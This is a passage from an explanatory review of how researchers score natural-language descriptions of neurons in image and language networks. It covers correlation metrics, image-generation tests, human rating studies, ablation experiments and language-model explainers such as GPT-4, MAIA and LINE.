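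Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, so the researchers also checked how well each metric ranks descriptions when the right answer is known. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and IoU 0.81. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random samples scored 0.66. IoU probably scores lower than the top three because it reduces each activation to on or off, and no single cut-off suits all neurons. The neurons tested were mostly output neurons, so the results are weaker evidence about hidden neurons, which may behave differently.

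Two of the three researchers had some stake in the outcome, since they use correlation to choose concepts in their linear explanations. But the argument against recall and AUC is simple arithmetic that anyone can check.

### Generating new images

Precision requires images of the described concept, and an ordinary dataset may have few or none. *CoSy* (short for concept synthesis), by Kopf and colleagues, gets them from an image generator. The method has three steps:

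1. It uses the description as the prompt for a text-to-image model, typically for 50 images.
2. It runs these images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network and records the neuron's average activation on each.
3. It compares the two groups.

Two scores compare the neuron's activations on generated images with its activations on control images. The first is the AUC, which here is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does. The second is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control group's activations.

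The method needs no human raters and can test any description that an image generator can depict. Kopf and colleagues checked it on 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet classifiers. With the correct class name as the description, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99. With random class names it was 0.44 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The neurons responded slightly more to generated images than to real photographs of the same class.

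They then tested descriptions of 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of six networks.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
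| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it uses AUC to choose its descriptions. On the difference in means, CLIP-Dissect comes first in all four convolutional networks. MILAN is often close to chance. Kopf and colleagues attribute much of this to descriptions such as "white areas" and "nothing", which a generator can't draw well. They argue that a good description should be easy to understand, so the low score is partly deserved. That argument is fair for "nothing", but "white areas" might accurately describe a neuron in an early layer. The generator's difficulty with such descriptions may also contribute to all methods' lower scores in earlier layers of the ResNet-18.

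A more serious limitation is that scoring with generated images favors descriptions that are too specific. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to the concept vector, which labels the generated images as showing the concept and the control images as not showing it, even though some control images do show it. The labels are therefore incomplete, much as in the missing-labels test.

Suppose a neuron fires on every dog and on nothing else. The control set has 10,000 photographs, including 500 of dogs, and the generator adds 50 dogs. The neuron fires on 550 images, but only the 50 generated ones have the label "dog", so the IoU of this perfect description is 0.09. Generated images therefore require a metric that missing labels barely affect, such as the AUC, which is still 0.975 here. But such a metric can't detect a description that is too narrow. The description "dalmatian", tested with 50 generated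 dalmatians, also gets 0.975. If the neuron responds a little more to dalmatians than to other dogs, "dalmatian" will have a larger difference in means than "dog".

This may also help explain why Bouanani and colleagues' contrastive method led clearly on generated images but hardly improved the correlation on real ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence, for instance by measuring precision on generated images and recall with human raters, then combining them into an F1 score. Alternatively, a model could label all the images, including the controls.

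### Asking people about more than the top images

Until recently, no study with human raters had used a metric that passes both tests, mainly because of the cost. Computing a correlation exactly requires someone to judge whether the concept is present in each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With three raters per image, evaluating one description of one neuron costs about $600.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and three colleagues made such a study affordable with two statistical techniques. The first determines which images raters see. Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of 180 images may contain no examples. They instead drew images in proportion to how much each was likely to contribute to the correlation, based on the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present. They drew one image in five uniformly at random. They then weighted each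 image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under their own sampling, so an image that was ten times as likely to be drawn counted a tenth as much. The weighting removes the bias of top-and-random samples, and the technique cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

The second technique deals with rater errors. The team tested Mechanical Turk workers on ten neurons whose concepts were ImageNet categories, and about 23% of the answers disagreed with ImageNet's labels. These errors matter most when the concept is rare. If 50 of 10,000 images show dalmatians and a rater errs at random on 23% of all the images, the rater will correctly mark about 39 images as dalmatians and wrongly mark nearly 2,300 others.

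The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to turn the answers into a probability. They start with a 5% chance that the concept is present, or odds of 1 to 19. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. After three yeses, the odds are about 2 to 1 and the probability is 66%. With two yeses and one no, the probability is 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. In a second version, SigLIP's estimate for the image replaces the 5%. If that estimate is 50%, three yeses raise the probability to 97%.

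Together, the two techniques reduced the cost about 40-fold, from an estimated $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. Five methods described each neuron, for a total of 1,000 descriptions. Two of the methods use large language models. These are Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron. For each description, three raters selected which of 180 images contained the concept.

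| Method | ResNet-50, fixed 5% | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, fixed 5% | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations, one concept | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

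The overall figure is an average that also includes a version with majority votes. Linear explanations came first in every version. With SigLIP's estimates, their lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant in both networks. With the fixed 5%, which is closer to a purely human judgment, it was significant against every method except CLIP-Dissect (p = 0.06 for the ResNet-50 and 0.43 for the ViT). The second result is the safer one to rely on, because the linear explanations also use SigLIP. The evidence that linear explanations beat the two methods based on language models is fairly good, but it is still uncertain whether they beat CLIP-Dissect by people's standards.

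The order of the weaker methods is not settled either. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues reported an earlier, smaller version of the study, with 90 images and two raters per image. As in the larger study, linear explanations ranked first and CLIP-Dissect second, but MAIA ranked ahead of INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. They estimated the raters' error at 13%, based on five neurons with unusually clear concepts.

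Describe-and-Dissect easily beat CLIP-Dissect when Bai and colleagues showed raters the top ten images, but it does slightly worse than CLIP-Dissect in the 2026 study. The study attributes the weak results of both language-model methods to descriptions that fit the highest activations too closely, and to quality that varies from neuron to neuron. A description that fits only the top ten images does well if raters see only those ten. Both methods also used models from 2024, a small Llama 3.1 for Describe-and-Dissect and GPT-4o for MAIA, so current models might do better.

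An independent check supports the ranking. For each class in three other image collections, the researchers found the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest to the class name and used that neuron as a classifier. Linear explanations identified the best classifiers in all three collections, though they were barely ahead of CLIP-Dissect on Places365 (AUC 0.727 versus 0.726). Describe-and-Dissect came last on two of the three.

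The raters agreed only weakly with one another, scoring 0.27 for the ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the ViT on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated images for the ten test neurons, so more careful raters would improve agreement. Some descriptions, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity", are also impossible to rate consistently. Raters without special knowledge may favor simple words over more accurate technical ones.

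The study covers only late layers of networks trained on ImageNet, which are a poor match for Broden's concepts. Network Dissection and MILAN were not in the human study because the researchers chose its five methods with an automated test that used SigLIP for labeling. MILAN had the lowest score in that test on both networks, with 0.09 on the ResNet-50 and 0.02 on the ViT.

Correlations based on SigLIP's labels alone had only about 15% more error than those from the human study. The researchers recommend using SigLIP alone when the budget covers fewer than 100 human ratings per description, combining it with human raters for 100 to about 1,000 ratings, and using human raters alone above that.

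### What a correlation of 0.15 means

A description with a correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations. For a neuron that fires on 50 of 10,000 images, a description could get this score by fitting all 50 and about 1,800 others, or by fitting 50 images of which only 8 activate the neuron. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Scores for the same ResNet-50 layer can differ widely between evaluations. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT reached AUCs of 0.95 and 0.96 there under CoSy, but their correlations in the human study were around 0.1. These results are compatible, as with Bau and colleagues' airplane neuron, because images of the described concept tend to activate the neuron more than average images do, but the presence or absence of the concept doesn't explain most of the neuron's behavior.

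Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the ratings, which lowers the correlation however good the description is. If three raters each erred at random on 23% of images and the majority decided, even a perfect description of a neuron that fires on 0.5% of images would score only about 0.15. Real raters probably make fewer mistakes on easy images. In the test with known labels, the estimated correlation was typically off by 20% to 25%. Linear explanations still scored only 0.24 and 0.30 with SigLIP's own labels, which are free of human errors but have others.

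A single word also can't predict how strongly a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on every dalmatian and nothing else, but the standard deviation of its activations on dalmatians equals their mean. The correlation for "dalmatian" is then about 0.71, even though no other single word would describe the neuron better.

The neurons probably account for much of the rest. One ResNet-50 neuron in the study responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept can describe it well. The researchers found no very high correlations in that network. In the ViT, several neurons had descriptions that scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that description-based scores for sparse autoencoder features also mix the quality of the description with how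 interpretable the feature is. Comparing methods on the same neurons avoids part of this problem, because every method is tested on the same difficult cases, but an average of 0.15 can't show how much a better method would improve the score.

All of these scores also test only what activates a neuron. A description can predict the activations perfectly without explaining how the network uses them, and Oikarinen and colleagues consider that use equally important to understand. Testing it requires changing the neuron's output and seeing how the network's answers change.

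## Whether single neurons carry the concepts they are named for

Calling a neuron a "lamp detector" implies that lamps activate it. The name also suggests that the network's information about lamps is in this neuron instead of spread over many, and that the network uses the neuron to recognize scenes with lamps. Researchers test where the information is by comparing single neurons with mixtures of neurons, and whether the network uses a neuron by switching it off.

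### Rotating a layer

At each position in an image, a layer with 256 neurons produces 256 numbers. A weighted sum of these numbers can also respond to lamps or dogs. Researchers call such a sum a direction, and a single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Szegedy and colleagues concluded in an earlier study that single neurons are no easier to interpret than random directions. If so, there is no particular reason to describe neurons rather than other directions.

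Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 on the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They replaced the neurons' outputs f(x) with 256 random mixtures,

r = Q f(x),

where Q is a random rotation matrix. A rotation loses no information, because multiplying r by the transpose of Q gives f(x) back.

With only two neurons, one for lamps and one for dogs, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

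r₁ = 0.71 × lamp + 0.71 × dog

r₂ = 0.71 × dog − 0.71 × lamp.

The first mixture, r₁, responds to both lamps and dogs, so neither word describes it well. But the next layer can still recover the lamp neuron as 0.71 × r₁ − 0.71 × r₂. If that layer's weights change to include this calculation, the network produces exactly the same outputs as before.

Bau and colleagues ran Network Dissection on the mixtures and found 80% fewer unique detectors than among the original neurons. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. When they retrained the layers above a rotated layer from scratch, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation.

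The original neurons are therefore much easier to name than random directions, even though the network doesn't need this property to be accurate. Zhou and colleagues may disagree with Szegedy and colleagues because the two groups judged directions differently. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest activations, while Zhou and colleagues measured IoU over the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture of neurons whose top images consistently contain heads, but whose IoU with "head" is lower than that of the best single neuron.

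The test doesn't show that each concept has its own neuron, or that neurons are the best directions for describing a layer. Random mixtures are a weak baseline because the typical weight in a random rotation of 256 neurons is about 1/16, so even a perfect lamp neuron contributes little to any one mixture.

### Why the neurons are special

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, offer an explanation based on the activation function. In AlexNet and similar networks, this is ReLU, the step that sets negative totals to zero. It acts on each neuron separately. Godfrey and colleagues asked which invertible matrices A have a matching matrix B such that

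ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x.

A later layer can undo a rotation applied after ReLU, such as the one in Bau and colleagues' test. It can fully undo a matrix applied before ReLU only if that matrix just reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number, which rules out most rotations. The network's arithmetic therefore treats individual neurons differently from other directions.

If this explanation is right, rotation should not make a layer without an activation function less interpretable. Godfrey and colleagues measured the share of interpretable directions in an ordinary ResNet-50 and in two networks with no activation function at the output of each block, a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt. Rotation lowered the share only in the ordinary ResNet-50. This may help explain why Bolukbasi and colleagues found random directions in BERT to be as meaningful as single neurons,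 since BERT's layer outputs don't pass through an activation function either. The AlexNet result is therefore a poor guide to layers whose outputs don't pass through an activation function.

Training also affects the number of detectors. Batch normalization reduced it, and Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its directions during training.

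Godfrey and colleagues also compared the neurons of separately trained networks. They connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with the same architecture, using a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale neurons. At most layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than about 10%. A connecting layer that could mix neurons freely did better. Many neurons seem to have a rough counterpart in the other network, but some information is in combinations of neurons that differ between networks.

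### Combinations that match a concept better

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, gave single neurons stronger competition. For each concept in Broden, they trained a set of weights that combines all the neurons of a layer. In the segmentation task, the combination has to outline the concept:

M(x) = σ(Σ w_k × [A_k(x) > T_k]).

The bracket is 1 where neuron k exceeds its top 0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Positions above 0.5 form the predicted mask. In the classification task, a weighted sum of the neurons' average activations predicts whether the concept is anywhere in the image.

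Fong and Vedaldi compared each combination with a single neuron in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using images that they had not used to choose the neuron or train the weights. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single neuron.

| Layer | Segmentation (682 concepts) | Classification (1,189 concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
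| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions are concepts with few training images or very small objects, which made the weights hard to train. Of the 133 failures in conv5 classification, 103 had at most 20 positive examples. The true share of concepts that a combination could capture better is therefore probably higher than the measured share.

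The number of neurons needed in a combination varies by task and type of concept. For segmentation in conv5, performance peaked at 8 neurons for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colors. For classification, performance leveled off by 50 neurons for most types and by about 15 for scenes.

Some of the advantage in segmentation comes from the threshold. It makes each neuron's mask so small that covering an average color would take at least 18 masks with no overlap, even if a single neuron tracked that color perfectly. The classification task doesn't use the threshold, so its results are better evidence that information about a concept is spread over several neurons.

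A single neuron can also respond to several concepts. Neuron 66 in conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In conv1, about 15% of the neurons were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts in segmentation. Much of this sharing is unavoidable, since conv1 has only 64 neurons for 682 concepts. But many neurons in other layers were not the best match for any concept, so a shortage of neurons doesn't fully explain the sharing.

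These results are consistent with the rotation test, because a neuron usually matches a concept better than a random direction does, and a direction trained to find the concept usually matches it better still. Neurons that do well on their own also tend to get large weights in the trained direction. In conv5, Fong and Vedaldi found a significant correlation between individual performance and weight for 82% of concepts. A description of a single neuron can therefore correctly identify part of the network's information about dogs while missing the rest.

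### From neurons to learned directions

Fong and Vedaldi also argue that a network that interprets complicated scenes probably needs many more concepts than a layer has neurons, so at least some concepts have to share neurons. This would produce polysemantic neurons such as the one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. However that neuron is described, it does not cleanly detect either one.

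Net2Vec can find a direction for "dog" only if someone has already labeled images of dogs. To describe an unfamiliar network, researchers need to find directions before they know which concepts the network represents. There are infinitely many candidate directions, and most random ones are hard to interpret.

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find candidates without labels. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions d_j and approximates each vector of activations as

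f(x) ≈ b + Σ s_j(x) d_j,

where b is a constant vector. A restriction during training keeps most of the strengths s_j(x) at zero for any given input. There can be many more directions than neurons, so dog faces and cupcakes can each have their own. This is the main reason that researchers moved from describing neurons to describing these features.

Moving from neurons to other units didn't require new kinds of description or scoring. The framework of Oikarinen and colleagues applies to anything that produces one number per input, including a neuron, a weighted sum of neurons or a sparse autoencoder feature. But the network doesn't necessarily use a feature that is easier to describe, so researchers have to test separately whether it does, as they do for neurons.

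### Removing neurons from a classifier and a generator

Bau and colleagues (2020) ablated chosen neurons, setting their output to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They started with the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they measured how well the network could tell images of that class from images of all the others, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

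For "ski resort", the four neurons whose individual removal did the most damage detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered the accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger removals gave these results:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
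| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important neurons reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training images and measured the damage on new ones, so luck in the ranking can't explain the effect.

This shows that the network depends mostly on a few neurons to recognize any one class. It is weaker evidence for the descriptions, because Bau and colleagues selected the neurons by how much accuracy fell without them and looked at their labels afterward. Snow and mountains suit a ski resort, but houses and trees would suit many scenes. A comparison across the whole layer is more informative, since neurons that were among the four most important for many classes had a higher IoU with their concept than neurons that were important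 for one class or none.

Bau and colleagues also examined adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. When an attack made the network label a ski resort a "bedroom", activation fell in the neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees. It rose in neurons for beds, heads and sofas, none of which were in the image. Over 1,000 attacked images, the neurons whose activation changed most were those important for the original class and the false one.

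The experiments on image generators test the descriptions more directly, because the researchers chose the neurons by label. In a generator trained on photographs of churches, they removed the 20 neurons with the highest IoU for "tree". The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 generated images. Other objects stayed in place, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had been.

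Almost half of the tree area remained, so neurons other than these 20 also produced trees. Similarly, one neuron in a kitchen generator was active mostly when the image contained a large window, but the generator often produced windows when that neuron was inactive.

The effect of turning neurons on depended on the surroundings. Forcing 20 door neurons to a high value usually added a door to a building, especially where there was already a window, but almost never added one in the sky or on a tree. "Door" is a reasonable name for what these neurons contribute, but their effect also depends on what the rest of the network is producing at that spot.

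### Do selective neurons matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned whether the neurons that are easiest to interpret are especially important. They measured how strongly each neuron favors one of the network's output classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A score of 1 means only one class activates the neuron, and 0 means all classes activate it equally. They then removed neurons one at a time and recorded how much the network's error on test images increased.

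In a small network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity had almost no relationship with the damage done by removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage (−0.428). Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were again no more important than the others. Morcos and colleagues therefore warned that studying highly selective neurons may be a misleading way to understand a network.

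However, selectivity for a class differs from matching a concept. In CIFAR-10, a neuron that fires equally for all six animal classes and never for the four vehicle classes has a selectivity of only 0.29, although "animal" describes it perfectly. Morcos and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which gives such a neuron a high score, and got similar results. But they did not measure whether neurons respond to features such as lamps or fur, and they say their findings may not apply to neurons selective for such features.

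In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that average performance is the wrong thing to measure. They removed a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

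Other neurons had similar effects. Removing one for waterfalls lowered the accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the neurons in the fifth convolutional layer each lowered the accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points when removed, but none of them changed overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes can look impressive just by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the rotated layer. This caused smaller drops in the worst-affected class, so the damage from removing single neurons isn't just a result of searching through many classes.

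Ablation experiments confirmed that removing more selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less. However, it caused a larger drop in accuracy for the class most affected by the removal. A neuron's highest IoU with any labeled concept also predicted this larger drop, but less well, probably because a neuron that detects a common object contributes to recognizing many scenes.

The full list of a neuron's IoU scores was more useful. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three AlexNets to predict from these scores which class would lose the most accuracy when they removed a neuron. On two other AlexNets, the classifier identified the correct class out of 365 for 38.7% of the neurons. This is probably the best evidence here that matching a neuron to concepts reveals something about how the network uses it.

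The two studies are compatible: a network's overall accuracy does not depend mainly on selective neurons, but many of them matter a great deal for a few classes. Training also affects how concentrated the information is. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the fifth convolutional layer, which disabled random neurons at every training step, removing a single neuron from the trained network reduced accuracy on any class much less. The layer also had far fewer neurons that matched a concept.

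Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether a network needs selective neurons at all. They added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Encouraging more selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

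They also checked whether the network had moved its selectivity from single neurons to mixtures of them, and it did not seem to have done so. Networks can therefore classify well without neurons that favor one class. An ordinary network can still use the selective neurons it has, as the youth hostel example shows. Selectivity may also help early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that it is important for learning in the first epochs, or passes through the training images.

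### Choosing neurons by their descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* used MILAN to describe the neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then ranked the neurons by properties of their descriptions, such as the number of adjectives. Hernandez and colleagues removed neurons in that order, 2% at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing neurons at random.

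Accuracy fell much faster than in the random trials when they started by removing neurons with many adjectives or prepositions in their descriptions. It fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combine very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes". They conclude that neurons for attributes and spatial relations are relatively important, and that neurons that each respond to dissimilar things are less so.

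The neurons' layer could explain much of this. Neurons whose descriptions contain many adjectives are most common in early layers, and those whose descriptions contain dissimilar words are most common in late ones. Morcos and colleagues found that removing neurons from early layers generally does more damage. Comparing neurons within the same layer would show whether the descriptions add information beyond the layer itself.

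The second experiment put the descriptions to practical use. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each. Half of the images had the name of the correct class written in the top left corner, so the network could learn to classify images by their text. In the test images, the text named a random class, usually the wrong one. The network classified 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.9% of the same kind of images without misleading text.

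The researchers examined 1,024 neurons, and MILAN's descriptions of 300 of them included "text", "word" or "letter". They ranked these 300 by how much accuracy on held-out training images fell when they removed each one, then deleted them one after another, starting with the least important. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 points, closing a little under half of the gap to the images without text. When they ranked all neurons the same way, ignoring the descriptions, the gain was less than 1 point.

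The 4.9-point gain is somewhat generous, because Hernandez and colleagues used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting neurons. Someone repairing a real network might not have such images. When the team used only the held-out training images to decide this, they deleted 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points.

The neurons that the network relied on for reading were probably the most responsible for its mistakes, but the ranking may also have put them among the last to be removed. Half of the held-out images had correct text, so removing these neurons would have lowered accuracy on those images. The experiment shows that the descriptions can narrow down a search for harmful neurons, but not that all 300 affected the network's answers.

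### Why an accurate description can be a poor guide to a neuron's effect

Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must change the concept's role in the network's predictions. A neuron can meet the first condition perfectly and still fail the second.

A neuron can match its description perfectly and still have little effect on the network's output, because later layers may give it little weight. If a neuron feeds directly into the output, its contribution to a class's score is its activation times the weight between them. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on every lamp and 0 on everything else, so "lamp" describes its activations perfectly, but its weight to "bedroom" is 0.01. A lamp then adds only 0.1 to the "bedroom" score, which changes the network's answer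 only if two classes are almost tied.

Redundancy is another problem, and Leavitt and Morcos consider it a major weakness of removing neurons one at a time. Suppose three lamp neurons each add 2 points to the score for "bedroom", which leads "living room" by 3. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 1 point, so the answer stays the same and each neuron looks unimportant. Removing two changes the answer to "living room". Real networks often have this kind of overlap. One ResNet, for example, has 37 neurons for "airplane".

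The effect of a neuron also depends on which classes the network has to tell apart. One of the neurons that Zhou and colleagues removed from an ImageNet network responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing it hurt classification of "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle" the most. This makes sense in hindsight because all three often have lettering on them, but few people would have predicted it from the neuron's description.

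A neuron's measured importance depends partly on the value the researcher substitutes for its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. Zero is a normal value for a ReLU neuron, while a constant average makes it look as if a weak version of the pattern were present in every image.

Freiesleben considers the evidence that single neurons represent human concepts very weak, because many neurons match their concept only loosely and don't play the same role in the predictions. This criticism seems right if the claim is that a concept is located in one neuron, given Net2Vec's results and the trees that remained after 20 tree neurons were removed. It is too strong if it means that the names are unrelated to what the neurons do, since removing the bed neuron mainly hurt the classification of rooms with beds,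 and removing tree neurons mainly removed trees. To learn how much a neuron matters, a researcher still has to intervene on it or use one of the later methods that describe a feature by its effect on the output.

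## Which problems returned with language-model explainers

From 2023 on, researchers increasingly used large language models to write the descriptions. These models don't need a fixed list of concepts, and some pipelines also create new inputs to test a description. But the description still depends on which inputs researchers give the model, and its score depends on how they evaluate it, so most problems of the earlier methods came back in some form.

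### How the new pipelines work

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain each neuron of GPT-2 and then to test the explanation. GPT-4 first read text excerpts along with the neuron's activation on every token (a word or part of a word) and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of further excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were also lower in deeper layers, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*.

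*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later extended the method to millions of sparse autoencoder features.

For image networks, Bai and colleagues built Describe-and-Dissect. A model called BLIP captions the images that most activate a neuron, along with crops of the regions that activate it. GPT-3.5 summarizes the captions into five candidate descriptions, and an image generator makes ten pictures for each. The program favors the candidate whose pictures activate the neuron most and look most like the original images.

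MAIA, from 2024, is an agent that chooses its own experiments and can pick exemplars, generate images and edit them. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) regard such agents as complex and hard to interpret, and use a fixed loop instead. LINE starts with ten ImageNet class names, five whose photographs strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. An image generator makes five pictures of each, and the neuron's average activation on them is the concept's score. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses the scores to propose a new concept, which is scored the same way. After ten rounds, the model also proposes a summary of the top three concepts. LINE returns the concept with the highest score.

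For neuron 1255 in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the list included these concepts:

| Concept | Origin | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| pool table | Starting list | 0.88 |
| dumbbell | Starting list | 0.72 |
| weightlifting | Language model, round 3 | 1.46 |
| weighted axis | Language model, round 5 | 0.16 |
| weight bar | Language model, round 10 | 0.64 |
| table-based exercise | Final summary | 0.66 |

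The label is therefore "weightlifting". In rounds 8 and 9, the model proposed "dumbbell" and "barbell", which were already on the list.

### Looking only at the strongest activations

MILAN describes a neuron from 15 images, and raters who see only a neuron's top images can't tell whether a description is too general. GPT-4 likewise wrote its explanations from excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. OpenAI takes even a score of 0.8 to mean only that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behavior at its highest activations.

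The scores also depend on the text used for scoring. Bau Lab calls them generally low but more encouraging on top-and-random samples, where overly general descriptions tend to go unnoticed.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues used a stricter test, treating each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all strings that refer to a concept and only on those. In the terms used for images, "all" corresponds to precision and "only" to recall. If a neuron fires only on years in the 1990s, the explanation "years" passes the "only" half of the test but fails the "all" half, because the neuron doesn't fire on other years, such as 1850.

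Huang and colleagues examined the explanations that GPT-4 had rated best, covering the top 0.6% of neurons, or about 1,800, and found high error rates even among these. The test is demanding because it requires a sharp line between firing and not firing, and another between strings that refer to the concept and strings that don't. A description could fail it and still be a useful hint. But readers would have trusted these explanations most, so the result is a strong reason not to rely on GPT-4's own scores.

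In vision, Describe-and-Dissect likewise lost its lead over CLIP-Dissect once raters saw more than the top images.

One fix is to include weakly activating inputs when writing the description. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* for neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They ran 1.2 million photographs through a "digital twin", a network trained to predict the neurons' responses. For each neuron, they gave the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro captions of the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest, and had it describe what drives the neuron and what suppresses it. This still leaves out images in the middle of the range, where most of them are.

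Testing a description in several ways also helps. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents describe neurons in language models. Their tests of these descriptions include predicting the neuron's activations and writing new inputs for it.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

The language models made both of these mistakes. Bills and colleagues credit one of their coauthors, Leo Gao, with first noticing that the explanations were "overly broad". They raised the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then having it revise the explanation using the neuron's activations on them. This resembles FALCON's use of similar images that don't activate a neuron, except that GPT-4 can invent cases that aren't in the original data.

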